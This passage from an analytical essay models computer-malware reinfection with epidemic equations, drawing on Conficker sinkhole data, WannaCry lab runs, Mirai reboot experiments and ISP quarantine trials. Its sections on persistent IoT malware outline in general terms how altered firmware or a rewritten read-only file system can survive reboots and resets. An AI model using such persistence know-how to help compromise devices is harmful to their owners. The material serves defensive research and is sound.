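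Breban and Blower (2005), in *The reinfection threshold does not exist*, objected that R0 = 1/σ is not a true threshold, because the system's behaviour does not change qualitatively there as it does at R0 = 1. The endemic level rises smoothly through R0 = 1/σ and remains stable. The infection's approach to that level does switch between damped waves and a steady approach, but at a different value of R0. Breban and Blower concluded that the reinfection threshold had no implications for public health policy.

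In their reply, *The reinfection threshold* (2005), Gomes, White and Medley conceded the mathematical point but argued that the threshold still matters in practice. If a vaccine gives everyone the same partial protection as a past infection, each case causes at most σR0 others. Vaccinating everyone can therefore eliminate the infection if R0 is below 1/σ, but not if it is above. They also pointed out that prevalence rises about a hundredfold around the threshold.

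Later work largely reconciles the two sides. In *The reinfection threshold, revisited*, Magpantay, Mao and colleagues (2023) show that as infections become short compared with a host's life, both the return from damped waves to a steady approach to equilibrium and the steepest rise in prevalence with increasing σ move towards R0 = 1/σ. In a closed population, the threshold is a real boundary between extinction and persistence. New susceptible hosts make the transition gradual, which is why Breban and Blower found a smooth curve.

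The change would be more gradual for most computers than for people. If infections last 10 days and owners replace cameras every five years with new susceptible ones, an infection takes up a larger part of a camera's life than a month-long illness does of a human life. With σ again at 0.25, the endemic level rises from about 1.4% at an R0 of 3 to 6% at 4 and 22% at 5. This increase is still steep, so lowering R0 from 5 to 3 reduces the endemic level far more than the plain SIS formula suggests.

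Protection that is both leaky and temporary allows more infection than protection with only one of these flaws. With an R0 of 3 and σ at 0.25, the infection dies out in a closed population if protection is permanent. If protection lasts a year on average, 5.7% of hosts are infected in the long run, about three times the 1.8% with complete immunity that lasts equally long. Any lapse removes the sharp boundary, because it gives the malware new susceptible hosts.

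### Hosts that are easier to take again

A break-in can also leave a host more vulnerable than before. The intruder may have copied its passwords or added its address to a list of easy targets, and removing the malware undoes neither. In that case σ is above 1, which Pagliara, Dey and Leonard (2018), in *Bistability and Resurgent Epidemics in Reinfection Models*, call compromised immunity. They prove that the leaky model, with any value of σ, has four possible outcomes in a closed population:

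| | σR0 below 1 | σR0 above 1 |
|---|---|---|
| R0 below 1 | The infection dies out | It dies out or persists, depending on how many hosts it starts with |
| R0 above 1 | It spreads in one wave and dies out | It persists |

The top right case requires σ to be above 1. Suppose R0 is 0.8 and σ is 2. In a population that had never had the malware, an infected host would infect 0.8 others, so a small outbreak would die out. If every host had been infected before, an infected host would infect 1.6 others, and the infection could persist with 1 − 1/1.6 = 37.5% of hosts infected.

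The first infections make later ones easier. When a quarter of hosts have been infected before, a new case causes an average of 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 1.6 = 1 other. Once the share is higher than that, even a small number of new infections can grow. If nobody has had the malware before, it needs a large enough start to reach this point. Pagliara and colleagues derive the critical fraction of hosts infected at the start:

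$$i_c = 1 - M(R_0 M)^{-1/\sigma}, \qquad M = \frac{\sigma R_0 - 1}{(\sigma - 1)R_0}$$

M is the fraction of never-infected hosts at which a new case causes exactly one other, here 0.75. The formula gives a critical starting level of 3.2% of hosts infected. If an attacker infects 3,000 of the 100,000 cameras at once, the infection dies out. If the attacker infects 3,500, the number of infected cameras falls at first, then climbs to 37,500.

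Pushing R0 below 1 can therefore prevent an outbreak but fail to end one that is already under way. Suppose the camera malware has an R0 of 3 and σ is 2, so that 83% of cameras are infected in the long run. Raising the cleanup rate from 0.1 to 0.375 a day lowers R0 to 0.8, but 37.5% of cameras stay infected. To end the infection through faster cleanup alone, owners would have to raise the rate above 0.6 a day. Alternatively, they could replace the stolen passwords when they clean the cameras, and if that returns σ to 1, an R0 of 0.8 is low enough to end the infection.

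Models with more stages of infection have the same property. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2022) find in *Backward bifurcation, basic reinfection number and robustness of a SEIRE epidemic model* that eradication is certain only if R0 is below a critical value less than 1. In the simpler model here, that value is 1/σ. Fang and Bliman (2023) let immunity lapse and allow reinfections to differ from first infections in *A two-stage SEIRS reinfection model with multiple endemic equilibria*. Their model can have two endemic levels even when R0 is 1 or lower.

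An infection that starts just above the critical fraction can seem to have disappeared and then return. Pagliara and colleagues simulated one with R0 = 0.5 and σ = 3, for which the critical fraction is 20.6%. Starting from 20.7%, the infection fell almost to zero within 20 average infection lengths, stayed there for more than 350, and then rose to 33%. If infections lasted 10 days, the quiet period would be nearly ten years.

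Such a long delay is unlikely on real networks. The outbreak would have to start within a fraction of a percentage point of the critical value, and the last infection would often end by chance during the quiet period. A shorter lull is more plausible. *Adaptive Susceptibility and Heterogeneity in Contagion Models on Networks* (2019) extends the result to networks whose hosts differ, and shows infection returning after a lull in a four-host example where only one host becomes easier to infect after its first infection.

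All these results assume that infected hosts cause the reinfections. If an attacker uses their own server to try a list of stolen passwords, the risk to each cleaned host doesn't depend on how many others are infected. There is then no critical fraction, and reinfections continue at any R0 until the owners change the passwords or the attacker stops.

### Measuring the parameters

Each number in these models corresponds to something that an administrator or researcher could measure.

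| Parameter | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| Cleanup rate (γ) | One divided by the average number of days from infection to cleanup |
| Spread rate (β) | The daily infection hazard of vulnerable hosts that have never had the malware, divided by the fraction of hosts infected at the time |
| Immune share (p) | The share of cleaned hosts on which the original way in no longer works |
| Immunity-loss rate (ω) | The daily hazard that a closed way in opens again |
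| Relative susceptibility (σ) | The reinfection hazard of cleaned hosts, divided by the first-infection hazard of similar hosts on the same days |

A technician can measure p and ω without waiting for reinfections by trying the factory password on cleaned devices. Suppose 500 of 1,000 cameras refuse it just after cleanup, so p is 50%. If 20 of those 500 accept it again 90 days later, ω is −ln(0.96)/90, or about 0.00045 a day, and immunity lasts six years on average. With an R0 of 3 and a cleanup rate of 0.1 a day, the endemic level would be about 0.6%. The test works even when attacks are rare, but it checks only one route of infection.

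Estimating σ is harder because hosts that have been infected once may have been at higher risk from the start. Rodrigues and colleagues discuss this problem for tuberculosis in the *Journal of Theoretical Biology*. Researchers in a South African area with high transmission had found that people who had already had tuberculosis caught it again at a higher rate than others caught it for the first time. Past infection might have made people more susceptible, but differences in risk between people could also explain the result.

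The same thing can happen with cameras. Suppose 10,000 cameras are directly exposed to the internet and have a 10% chance of infection each week, while 90,000 sheltered ones have a 1% chance. In the first week the malware infects 1,000 exposed cameras and 900 sheltered ones. Owners clean all of them without changing any passwords. In the second week the malware reinfects about 109 of these 1,900 cameras, or 5.7%, but infects only 1.8% of the others. σ appears to be about 3, although the first infection did not change any camera's chance of being infected again.

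Comparing cleaned cameras with equally exposed ones that have never been infected would give the correct value of 1. Failing to match exposure could lead a defender to expect the infection to survive even when R0 is below 1. If exposure alone explains the higher reinfection rate, there is no second stable state, and bringing R0 below 1 is enough to end the infection, provided the calculation of R0 includes the differences in exposure.

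## Model fitting: what infection counts reveal about recovery

Researchers usually have a count of infected machines over time, and rarely have records that follow individual machines through infection and cleanup. They fit a model to the count by searching for the rates that bring the model's curve closest to it. A better fit from an SIR curve than from an SIS curve does not by itself show that cleaned machines were immune. Researchers have fitted such models to data from a worm that spread across the internet, laboratory outbreaks and a year of antivirus reports.

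### Conficker, a worm that both models fit

The Conficker worm appeared in 2008 and spread through a flaw in Windows, USB sticks and shared folders. At its peak it was on an estimated nine million computers. Defenders registered the domain names that infected machines contacted for instructions and directed the traffic to their own server, called a sinkhole. *A Time-dependent SIS-model for Long-term Computer Worm Evolution* (Märtens, Asghari and colleagues) uses the sinkhole's logs from February 2009 to September 2014, which contain more than 178 million IP addresses. Several machines can share an address, and one machine can have many addresses over time, which leads to overcounting. To limit this, the study counts the distinct addresses in each hour and averages the hourly counts over each week.

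Their model is SIS with a constant spread rate and a cleanup rate that changes over time:

$$\frac{di}{dt} = \beta i(1-i) - \gamma(t)\, i$$

In the version they preferred, γ(t) is a quadratic. If t runs from 0 to 1 over the 280 weeks of data, the fitted spread rate is 12.03, or about 0.043 new infections per infected machine per week, and the fitted cleanup rate is

$$\gamma(t) = -5.57 + 46.58\,t - 30.99\,t^2$$

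The model has an adjusted R² of 0.99, so it accounts for nearly all the variation in the weekly counts, even after a penalty for its number of parameters. Ordinary SIR, with constant rates and one fewer parameter, also scores 0.99, so the worldwide count gives no reason to prefer either model.

The two models still give different long-run forecasts. SIR predicts that Conficker will die out. In the fitted SIS model, the cleanup rate at the end of the data is 10.0, so R0 is 1.2. If cleanup continued at that rate, infection would settle at about 17% on a scale where the peak is 90%. The SIS forecast depends on the polynomial chosen for the cleanup rate. Märtens and colleagues also tried a cubic, which again scores 0.99. Its spread rate is 7.3 and its final cleanup rate is 8.9, so R0 is 0.8 and the worm dies out.

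The quadratic also gives a negative cleanup rate for roughly the first 37 weeks, which would mean that cleanup was infecting machines. The constant spread rate is too low to produce the early growth, and the fit makes up the difference by making γ(t) negative. This is a good reason not to treat γ(t) as a measurement of what owners were doing.

SIS did better on smaller populations. It fit worse than SIR in only three of 40 individual countries, partly because some countries' counts levelled off instead of falling further. In one provider's network, infections rose again after the peak, which SIR can't reproduce. This second rise is some evidence against SIR, but newly connected unpatched machines could also have caused it, and a model with more parameters fits noise more easily.

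SIR's good fit to the worldwide count is weak evidence of immunity too. A patch for the Windows flaw already existed when the data begin, and Märtens and colleagues suggest that much of the slow decline came from old machines failing or owners replacing them. Scrapped computers count as removed in SIR, so the model can fit this decline whether or not cleaned computers still in use were immune.

### How a rising cleanup rate imitates immunity

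Märtens and colleagues found it surprising that both models fit the same data, and wondered whether SIR was a special case of theirs. For the number of infected hosts, it is. Since s = 1 − i − r, the SIR equation for infected hosts is

$$\frac{di}{dt} = [\beta(1-i) - \beta r - \gamma]\, i$$

An SIS model produces exactly the same curve if its cleanup rate is

$$\gamma(t) = \gamma + \beta r(t)$$

During an SIR outbreak, the immune fraction r rises along an S-shaped curve. The cleanup rate fitted to Conficker also becomes more S-shaped as the polynomial gains terms. Märtens and colleagues interpret this as a change in how effectively people removed the worm, but growing immunity would produce the same shape in the fitted cleanup rate if the model left immunity out.

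An SIS model also produces the same infection curve as an SIR model if its spread rate, β, falls in proportion to the share of clean hosts that would still be susceptible under SIR. Filtering the worm's traffic, for example, could lower β without making any cleaned host immune.

Under SIR, 94% of the 100,000 cameras catch the malware once if the spread rate is 0.3 a day and the cleanup rate is 0.1. The number of infected cameras is the same every day if no camera ever becomes immune but owners get faster at restarting infected ones, so that the cleanup rate rises from 0.1 to 0.38 a day along the path given by the formula. The number of first infections is also the same, because a camera that has never had the malware faces the same daily risk. But the total number of infections is about 227,000 instead of 94,000, and the additional 133,000 are all reinfections.

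### Data that record only first infections

WannaCry, a ransomware worm from 2017, spread between Windows computers without anyone having to open a file. Chernikova, Gozzi and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling Self-Propagating Malware with Epidemiological Models*, used 15 recordings of it spreading among 51 virtual machines. The recordings differ in how many scans the worm ran in parallel and how long it waited between them. Infected machines paused between attacks for very uneven lengths of time, so the researchers added a dormant state, in which a machine is infected but not currently attacking others. With d as the dormant fraction, a as the rate at which infected machines go dormant and b as the rate at which they resume, the model is

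$$\frac{ds}{dt} = -\beta s i, \qquad \frac{di}{dt} = \beta s i - \gamma i - a i + b d$$

$$\frac{dd}{dt} = a i - b d, \qquad \frac{dr}{dt} = \gamma i$$

They call it SIIDR (susceptible, infected, infected dormant, recovered). They compared it with simpler models using the Akaike information criterion, a score that rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. Lower scores are better. SIIDR had the lowest score in 14 of the 15 recordings, and SIR beat SIS in 13. With eight parallel scans and five seconds between them, for example, SIS scored 104, SIR −35 and SIIDR −121. The paper says SIIDR also beat SI, a model with no recovery, but its table of scores omits SI.

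The data could not have shown a reinfection, so these results are weaker evidence for immunity than they appear. Chernikova and colleagues counted a machine as infected from its first attempt to attack another, and fitted the running total of such machines, which a second infection would not change. They take the flat final stretch of that total as confirmation that recovered machines stay recovered, but it would also be flat if the worm were reinfecting the same few machines.

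The comparison also put SIS at a disadvantage. For each model, the researchers added up the infected, dormant and recovered machines and compared the sum with the running total. SIS has no dormant or recovered class, so its sum includes only the machines infected at that moment. A fairer test would have used the number of machines infected at least once in the SIS simulation.

The evidence for recovery is that infected machines went silent long before the recordings ended, but a machine that had crashed or simply stopped scanning would look the same. In each run, the worm contacted about 35 machines and infected between 5 and 10. Chernikova and colleagues suggest that some of the others may have been immune from the start. If so, the worm could have run out of vulnerable machines, and the total number of infections would have levelled off without any recovery.

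The fitted rates are also very uncertain. Across the recordings, the average estimate ranges from 0.05 to 0.47 per time step for the spread rate and from 0.04 to 0.66 for the cleanup rate. For the run with four parallel scans half a second apart, the averages are 0.45 and 0.66, but the search that produced the model scores gave 0.01 for both. Chernikova and colleagues acknowledge that several sets of rates can produce the same output and recommend collecting data on more than the number of infected machines.

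Antivirus companies can observe far more machines. Levy, Rubin and Yom-Tov (2019), in *Modeling infection methods of computer malware in the presence of vaccinations*, used a year of reports from Microsoft Defender, starting in April 2017. For each malicious file that appeared on at least 200 machines, they counted the new machines it appeared on each day. They used the ordinary SIR equations for malware that spreads between machines. For malware that people pick up from an infected website, they replaced the infection term βsi with βs, because the risk doesn't depend on how many other machines are infected.

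The paper compares each file's daily counts with a library of ready-made curves and chooses the one with the highest correlation. The library covers values of R0 from 0.7 to 5 and cleanup rates from 0.000001 to 0.01, but the paper doesn't report the rates chosen for each file. Over the 130 files in the main test, the average correlation was only 0.30 (0.35 for website malware and 0.16 for malware that spreads between machines). A correlation of 0.30 accounts for only about 9% of the variation in a file's daily counts.

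The paper's headline correlation of 0.84 is between the rankings of files by predicted and actual total infections. Levy and colleagues scaled each prediction to the file's first 30 days, so it already contained information about the size of the outbreak. The ranking could help an antivirus company decide which malware to deal with first, but it doesn't test recovery.

As in the WannaCry study, counting first appearances hides reinfection. Levy and colleagues also identify malware by its exact file contents, so a slightly altered copy that reinfects a machine counts as a first infection by different malware. Their "time to eradication" has the same problem because it ends when 99% of the machines that ever report the file have done so, and reinfections could continue after that. This time averaged 51 days when an antivirus update arrived before malware had reached about 60% of susceptible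 machines, and 164 days when the update arrived later.

Newer models fit better but don't test their assumptions about recovery. Kumar, Ghosh and Kumar (2026), in *E-UDE*, combine epidemic equations with a neural network and report an error about 66% lower than a classical equation's on Code Red data. Their equations assume, reasonably, that machines cleaned but not patched become susceptible again. Because the neural network adjusts the infection rate to make up for whatever the equations miss, a wrong assumption about recovery might not noticeably worsen the fit. Ghosh and Kumar (2026), in *Internet malware propagation*, let immunity lapse, but take the default rate of lapse from earlier literature.

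### When counts can separate the models

The early growth rate is β − γ in both models, so it doesn't determine β and γ separately. A growth rate of 0.2 a day could come from a β of 0.3 and a γ of 0.1, which makes R0 3, or from 0.6 and 0.4, which makes it 1.5. *Post-death Transmission of Ebola* shows the same problem in a human disease, with SIR curves for different values of R0 that fit the early data equally well and then diverge.

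A longer series can help if the rates stay constant. *Program Synthesis for Simulation-Based Inference* (2026) describes a test of an automated method on simulated outbreaks among 1,000 individuals. The method identified SIS correctly in 9 of 10 runs and SIR in 8 of 10, but it could not separate several close variants of the models. SIS was easy to recognise because infections levelled off instead of declining. Temporary immunity is harder to detect because it looks permanent until it starts to lapse. *Identifiability and Observability Analysis for Epidemiological Models* (2025) reports that SIR and SIRS are difficult to tell apart early on when only some infections are observed, even in noise-free data.

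With real malware, infection counts could plateau because of new machines or decline because of faster cleanup, so the same totals can have opposite explanations. Suppose two offices each have six cameras, labelled A to F, and a technician cleans every infected camera at the end of each week.

| Week | Infected cameras in each office | Office 1 | Office 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | A | A |
| 2 | 2 | B, C | A, B |
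| 3 | 2 | D, E | A, B |
| 4 | 1 | F | A |

Both offices report six infections and six cleanups, and both counts rise and fall as in a small SIR outbreak. No camera in office 1 is infected twice, but four of the six infections in office 2 are reinfections. A log of only first infections would show office 2's outbreak ending in week 2, although the technician still had three cleanups to do after that week.

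### The record that would settle it

To distinguish these histories, researchers need to know when each host was infected, cleaned and reinfected, and how long they observed each cleaned host, including those that stayed clean. Cleaned cameras in office 1 had no reinfections in nine camera-weeks at risk, while those in office 2 had four reinfections in five camera-weeks. If all six cameras in office 1 had been equally at risk every week, the chance of six infections hitting six different cameras would have been about 2%, so the camera histories provide evidence of immunity that the weekly totals could not.

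Beta and gamma can be calculated from partial infection histories. *Modelling, Analysis, Observability and Identifiability of Epidemic Dynamics with Reinfections* (2022) proves that, in an SIS model with a known replacement rate, counting first infections separately from all infections is enough. Suppose owners replace cameras every five years, beta is 0.3 per day and gamma is 0.1 per day. In the long run, about two thirds of cameras are infected, and only 0.8% of the infected cameras are on their first infection. Doubling beta and gamma leaves the infected share almost unchanged but halves the share on their first infection to 0.4%.

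That calculation assumes SIS, so it can't test whether cleaned hosts are immune. Testing for immunity requires the dates for each host, with an identifier that stays the same when the host's internet address changes. A sinkhole log of addresses lacks such an identifier, but studies that follow individual internet customers can connect a cleanup with what happened afterwards. Researchers should also record whether each cleanup removed all the malware and closed the way in.

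## Laboratory tests: what a reboot, reset or reinstallation restores

In a laboratory, researchers can record what infection counts leave out. They infect a device, clean it by a known method, reconnect it to the internet and time what happens next. The usual cleaning methods return the device to an earlier state, which may include the weakness that let the malware in, or even the malware itself.

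| Action | What it removes | What it can bring back | Effect in the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reboot | Malware held only in memory | Login services that the malware had shut down | I → S, so p is 0 |
| Factory reset | The owner's settings and often files that malware added | The factory password or an open service | I → S, or R → S on a protected host, which adds to ω |
| Reinstallation from an old copy | Malware on the disk | Flaws that later patches had fixed | I → S or R → S |
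| Rollback to a snapshot | Every change since the snapshot | Old flaws and passwords, or malware saved in the snapshot | I → S, R → S or a return to I |
| Reboot or reset with malware in the firmware | Nothing lasting | The malware | Relapse: the host stays in I |

### Reboots

Brierley, Pont and colleagues explain in *Persistence in Linux-Based IoT Malware* that most malware for cameras, routers and similar devices, including Mirai, disappears at a reboot. The reboot also undoes the malware's other changes in memory, including its defences against rivals. According to Antonakakis, April and colleagues in *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, Mirai shuts down the remote-login services on devices it infects. This stops competing malware from getting in the same way. A reboot restarts those services, leaving the device open to every strain that has its password.

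Çetin, Gañán and colleagues, in *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things*, measured how long a device stays clean after a reboot. They tested a camera, a printer, a home router, three network storage units and a satellite TV receiver, all with default passwords and open login services. They infected each one with a copy of Mirai, connected it to the internet until it sent malicious traffic, and rebooted it. Afterwards, none of the seven had a suspicious process running or sent malicious traffic. One still had the malware's file in permanent storage, but nothing started it.

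The researchers then reconnected the devices without changing anything else and watched for new attack traffic. They did this three times per device. The last column below shows their average times converted into probabilities, assuming a constant hazard.

| Device | Average time to reinfection | Chance of reinfection within 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Router | 1 min 50 s | 93% |
| Satellite TV receiver | 5 min 35 s | 59% |
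| Storage unit 1 | 14 min 35 s | 29% |
| Printer | 19 min | 23% |
| Storage unit 3 | 37 min 47 s | 12% |
| Storage unit 2 | 47 min 9 s | 10% |
| Camera | None in 48 hours | – |

According to the paper's text, five of six devices were reinfected within an hour, but its results table shows six of seven. The averages are rough because each device was tested only three times, though the 26-fold difference between the router and the slowest storage unit is probably too large to be chance.

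Rebooting these six devices achieved almost nothing. An owner who every night rebooted the storage unit that took longest to be reinfected would keep it clean about 3% of the time. Cleaning other devices nearby wouldn't help much either, because the attacks came from all over the internet. For one household or office, nearly all of the reinfection risk is the outside hazard, ε, which local cleaning doesn't change.

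The camera escaped infection because its login service refused every login for 30 minutes after one failed attempt, and so many infected devices were guessing passwords that the service was locked most of the time. This probably delays infection rather than preventing it. If one guess gets through every half hour, and each is a random choice from Mirai's list of 62 username and password pairs, one of which is correct, infection takes 31 hours on average. The camera would then have about a one-in-five chance of staying clean for 48 hours. The lockout protects a camera equally well before and after its first infection, so it lowers β and has no effect on p or σ.

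Çetin and colleagues tested only one removal step in the laboratory, a reboot. They did not test a new password, a firmware update or a factory reset, so the experiment doesn't confirm that a new password prevents reinfection with Mirai.

### How the hazard changes over time

In *An Update On DVR Malware*, Ullrich (2017) of the SANS Technology Institute describes a longer test on a video recorder with a well-known default password. Malware often closes remote login after infecting a device, so he used a remote-controlled outlet to cut the recorder's power every five minutes, which restored remote login and let him keep counting. Over 45 hours and 42 minutes, 1,254 different internet addresses used the correct password, or about one every two minutes. He counted logins rather than completed infections, and his firewall blocked the recorder's outgoing traffic, which may have stopped some malware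 from installing itself.

Earlier tests of exposed recorders found slower attacks. Help Net Security's *Attackers rope DVRs in bitcoin-mining botnet in record time* reported in 2014 that a recorder straight out of the box lasted one day. When Mirai appeared two years later, the SANS Internet Storm Center tested a recorder and saw successful logins a couple of times an hour. Login attempts arrived about every minute and often overwhelmed the recorder, so the true hazard may have been higher.

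The three results aren't strictly comparable because the recorders differed, as did the passwords that attackers were trying. But all three recorders had the same kind of weakness, and much of the increase probably came from the growing number of infected devices searching for others, which raises i and therefore the force of infection, βi. All of these exposure tests, including the one by Çetin and colleagues, are at least seven years old. A device with a default password could stay uninfected for a longer or shorter time today, depending on how many infected devices are searching for it.

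### Malware that survives a reboot

In *Persistent IoT Malware*, Hara, Tamiya and colleagues (2019) checked whether a reboot clears other malware as reliably as it clears Mirai. They collected 45 samples in late 2016 and ran each on the devices with a compatible processor. Of the 80 sample-device combinations, 72 produced a working infection, and none of these was still running after a power cycle. This supports the reboot result of Çetin and colleagues but is not fully independent of it. The two papers share three authors, and their seven devices match closely by type, so they may have used some of the same equipment.

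On the printer, seven of the eight samples that ran left files that remained after a reboot. The printer's storage was writable, and the malware didn't restart only because there was no instruction to start it. When Hara and colleagues added such an instruction to the startup script, a harmless test program ran again after each reboot. The same change worked on three mobile routers with writable storage, but a reboot undid it on the other six devices.

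On two of those six, read-only storage protected against a changed startup script but not against changed firmware. The researchers downloaded the manufacturer's firmware update, added the test program to it, and installed the altered version. The program then ran after every reboot.

Soeda, Inoue and colleagues (2023), in *Assessment Method for Persistent Malware Infection on IoT Devices*, gathered 101 samples of real malware from 14 families that security companies had described as persistent. Thirteen survived a reboot on at least one test device, three of them only after the researchers had modified the samples. This 13% is a poor estimate of how common persistence is, because another 35 samples failed with errors and the researchers had chosen families already reported to be persistent.

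The devices in this experiment had no internet connection, so any malware running after the reboot must have come from the device itself. Keeping a cleaned device offline for a while and checking whether the malware returns can reveal a relapse, as long as the malware doesn't need the internet to start. Reinfection from the internet can happen only after the device is back online.

Confusing reinfection with an infection that never ended leads to the wrong remedy. A new password will keep out malware that returns to a camera through its factory password, but it won't remove malware that survives in the firmware. In the models, γ should exclude reboots that fail to remove the malware. If owners reboot infected devices at a rate of 0.2 a day but half of the reboots fail to clean the device, γ is 0.1 a day, and R0 is twice the value calculated from the reboot rate.

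### Factory resets

A factory reset can remove malware that survives a reboot, but it doesn't always. Soeda and colleagues wrote a test program that imitated persistent malware, and it survived a reboot on 7 of 12 devices. The most thorough reset that each device offered removed it from six of those seven. On the seventh, a router, the program had changed a file that controls what runs at startup, and the reset left the change in place. Deleting the program and repairing the changed files by hand worked on all seven.

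They tried each method once per device, and no real malware sample had persisted on that router, so the failure shows that this can happen but not how often it does. Repair by hand is also a poor substitute for a reset, because it requires knowing which files the malware changed. *Difficult for Thee, But Not for Me* likewise notes that persistent malware takes targeted manual effort to remove. Soeda and colleagues list reinstalling the firmware as a third method but report no results for it.

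Brierley and colleagues describe how an attacker could make malware survive a reset. Many devices load their software from a compressed, read-only file system. The attacker copies this file system, adds malware, and writes the altered version over the original. A reset that erases only the owner's settings doesn't remove the altered version, so the device loads the malware the next time it starts. If the malware also blocks resets and updates, removing it may require specialist equipment.

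A reset that removes the malware can also restore the password that let it in. The internet provider in the study by Çetin and colleagues at first told customers to reset all their devices to factory defaults and then choose strong passwords. Between these two steps, the device accepts the default password. If the device is exposed to the internet and its owner takes five minutes to set a new password, the chance of reinfection within those five minutes ranges from 10% to 93% for the six devices that Mirai reinfected in the laboratory. Customers in quarantine were probably safe, because the provider had cut off nearly all their traffic.

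A revised notice to customers avoided the gap by putting the password change before the restart. CISA's advice to do both while the device is offline also avoids it.

The notice also included a factory reset of the customer's own modem or router. On some models, this closes open ports and turns off settings that let outsiders reach devices in the home. Resetting the router can therefore protect a camera that still has its factory password, even though resetting the camera itself can make it vulnerable again. The reset may also restore the router's factory password, so the notice told customers to set a new one.

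Owners also reset devices for reasons unrelated to malware, such as a forgotten password, and these resets add to ω. If owners reset a protected camera once every four years on average and keep the factory password after half of those resets, ω is 0.125 a year and immunity lasts eight years on average. To estimate ω for a real device, researchers would need to know how often owners reset it, which none of these tests measured.

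### Reinstallation and rollback

Reinstalling a computer's operating system usually removes malware from the disk, but it also restores the software as it was when the installation copy was made. If an administrator had reinstalled a server patched against Code Red from its original disc, the server would have been vulnerable until the administrator installed the patch again.

The risk of reinfection depends on how long patching takes and whether attackers can reach the machine in the meantime. Suppose a worm reaches an exposed, unpatched PC every 20 minutes on average, and downloading the patches takes an hour. The PC then has a 95% chance of being infected before the download finishes. Installing the patches from a disc before connecting the PC removes this risk, as does a firewall that blocks the worm's traffic.

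An administrator can save the state of a virtual machine, which is a computer simulated in software, as a snapshot and return to it later. Rolling back to a snapshot from before a patch removes the patch, so the machine becomes susceptible again even if it has never been infected. A snapshot taken during an infection brings back the malware, as with the infected backups that NIST warns about. Some snapshots also save the contents of memory, so they can restore malware that an ordinary reboot would have cleared.

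Frequent rollbacks raise both the cleanup rate and the immunity-loss rate. Suppose a company rolls back each of its virtual machines once a day on average, at random times, to a clean image with an unpatched flaw. The cleanup rate is at least 1 a day, so malware with a spread rate of 0.3 a day dies out. If the spread rate is 3 a day and there is no other cleanup, R0 is 3 and two thirds of the machines are infected in the long run. Patching a running machine protects it for only a day on average, until the next rollback removes the patch. If the company patches the image, every later rollback leaves the machine patched.

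Çetin, Hara, Soeda and their colleagues all tested small devices, so their results give no reinfection rate for PCs or virtual machines.

### From the laboratory to the home

The times Çetin and colleagues measured apply to vulnerable devices that anyone on the internet can reach. Many cameras and storage units in homes sit behind a router that blocks incoming connections unless the owner or the device itself has opened a port. Such a device may keep its factory password for years without being infected with Mirai, as long as no other device in the home is infected. It is still susceptible in the sense that the password works, but its hazard of infection is close to zero.

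The experiment also can't provide σ, the relative susceptibility of a cleaned device. The researchers infected the devices themselves, so there is no natural time to first infection to compare with the time to reinfection. The experiment can't provide p either, because p depends on what owners do after they discover an infection.

Çetin and colleagues used the laboratory result to interpret their field data. They reasoned that no vulnerable device with a direct connection would stay clean for 21 days, so a customer who disappeared from the infection records for that long must have done more than reboot. For the devices in their table, that is almost certainly right. Even the storage unit that took longest to be reinfected would on average have caught Mirai more than 600 times in 21 days if rebooted after every infection. But the argument assumes that the device was still online and exposed.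 A customer might have unplugged it, or reset the router so that attackers could no longer reach the device. Either could help explain why only 5% of the customers they followed had another infection in the next five months.

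## Field trials: reinfection among internet customers told to clean up

In a laboratory, a researcher decides how to clean a device and whether to reconnect it, but at home the owner may change the password, unplug the device or do nothing. Çetin and colleagues studied how often infections return in homes by following 220 customers of a medium-sized European internet provider who had a Mirai infection on their connection.

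In the first stage, from June to October 2017, the provider put 97 customers in quarantine, which the industry calls a walled garden. They could reach only 41 approved websites, including antivirus tools, webmail and online banks. Any other address led to a notice about the infection. Customers could release themselves by filling in a form about what they had done, ask staff to release them, or wait 30 days. The provider could not check that the device was clean.

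In the second stage, from November 2017 to April 2018, the researchers randomly divided 123 other customers into three groups. The provider quarantined 40 with a clearer notice, emailed another 40, and told the remaining 43 nothing for two weeks. The researchers also tracked infected customers on two of the provider's other networks, who received no notices.

Nobody inspected the devices. The researchers looked for each customer's internet address in three records of malicious traffic:

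- daily reports from the Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit that tracks hijacked machines
- a honeypot, which imitates vulnerable devices to attract attacks
- a darknet, a block of about 300,000 unused addresses that has no legitimate visitors

Mirai is easy to recognise in the darknet because each of its probes carries the target's IP address in a field that normally holds a random number. The provider's records linked IP addresses to customers, so a change of address could not be mistaken for a cleanup.

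An infected device can also go unnoticed for days, so the researchers counted a customer as clean at 14 days only if no record showed an infection in the following 21 days.

| Group | Customers | Clean within 14 days | Median infection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarantine, clearer notice | 40 | 92% | 26 hours |
| Quarantine, original notice | 97 | 88% | 27 hours |
| Email | 40 | 77% | 74 hours |
| No notice for two weeks | 43 | 74% | 66 hours |
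| Cheaper subsidiary, no notice | 61 | 74% | 51 hours |
| Business network, no notice | 62 | 58% | 198 hours |

Quarantine worked significantly better than no notice (p = 0.036). Email made no detectable difference, although groups of 40 are too small to rule out a modest effect.

The high cleanup rate without notice makes sense for malware that a restart removes, since owners who switch a device off clean it by accident. In the group with no notice, about 37% of infections appeared in the darknet only once or twice and vanished within an hour. Business customers probably leave their devices running, which would explain their slower cleanup. Some customers in the no-notice group went into quarantine after two weeks, which may have kept them clean during the extra 21 days. But the subsidiary's customers had the same 74% without quarantine.

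### Five returns in five months

A restart should leave the device open to reinfection, so the researchers checked whether the 97 customers from the first stage reappeared in any of the records over the next five months. Only five did, or 5.2%. With the formula for a constant hazard,

$$h = \frac{-\ln(1-5/97)}{5} \approx 0.011 \text{ per month}$$

or about 1.1% a month. Because there were only five cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.3% to 2.5%. The 97 also include customers who were still infected after two weeks. If all five returns came from the 85 or so who were clean by then, the rate is 1.2% a month.

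At a reinfection rate of 1.1% a month, the average wait for reinfection would be nearly eight years. In the laboratory, the storage unit that lasted longest was reinfected with Mirai after 47 minutes on average, a hazard almost 90,000 times higher.

The counting rule hides some reinfections. During the first 35 days, the researchers treated every new sighting as part of the original infection. If a customer restarted a camera and Mirai retook it within the hour, the researchers counted the camera as never clean. Of the 220 customers, 34 had a sighting in the extra 21 days, and some of those sightings were probably reinfections.

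This explains only a small part of the gap. About 12 of the 97 customers were not clean at two weeks. Even if all of them had cleaned their devices and been reinfected, the total would be 17 reinfections, or 18%. The same assumption gives 26% over 35 days for the group that received no notice. Both figures are far below the laboratory result.

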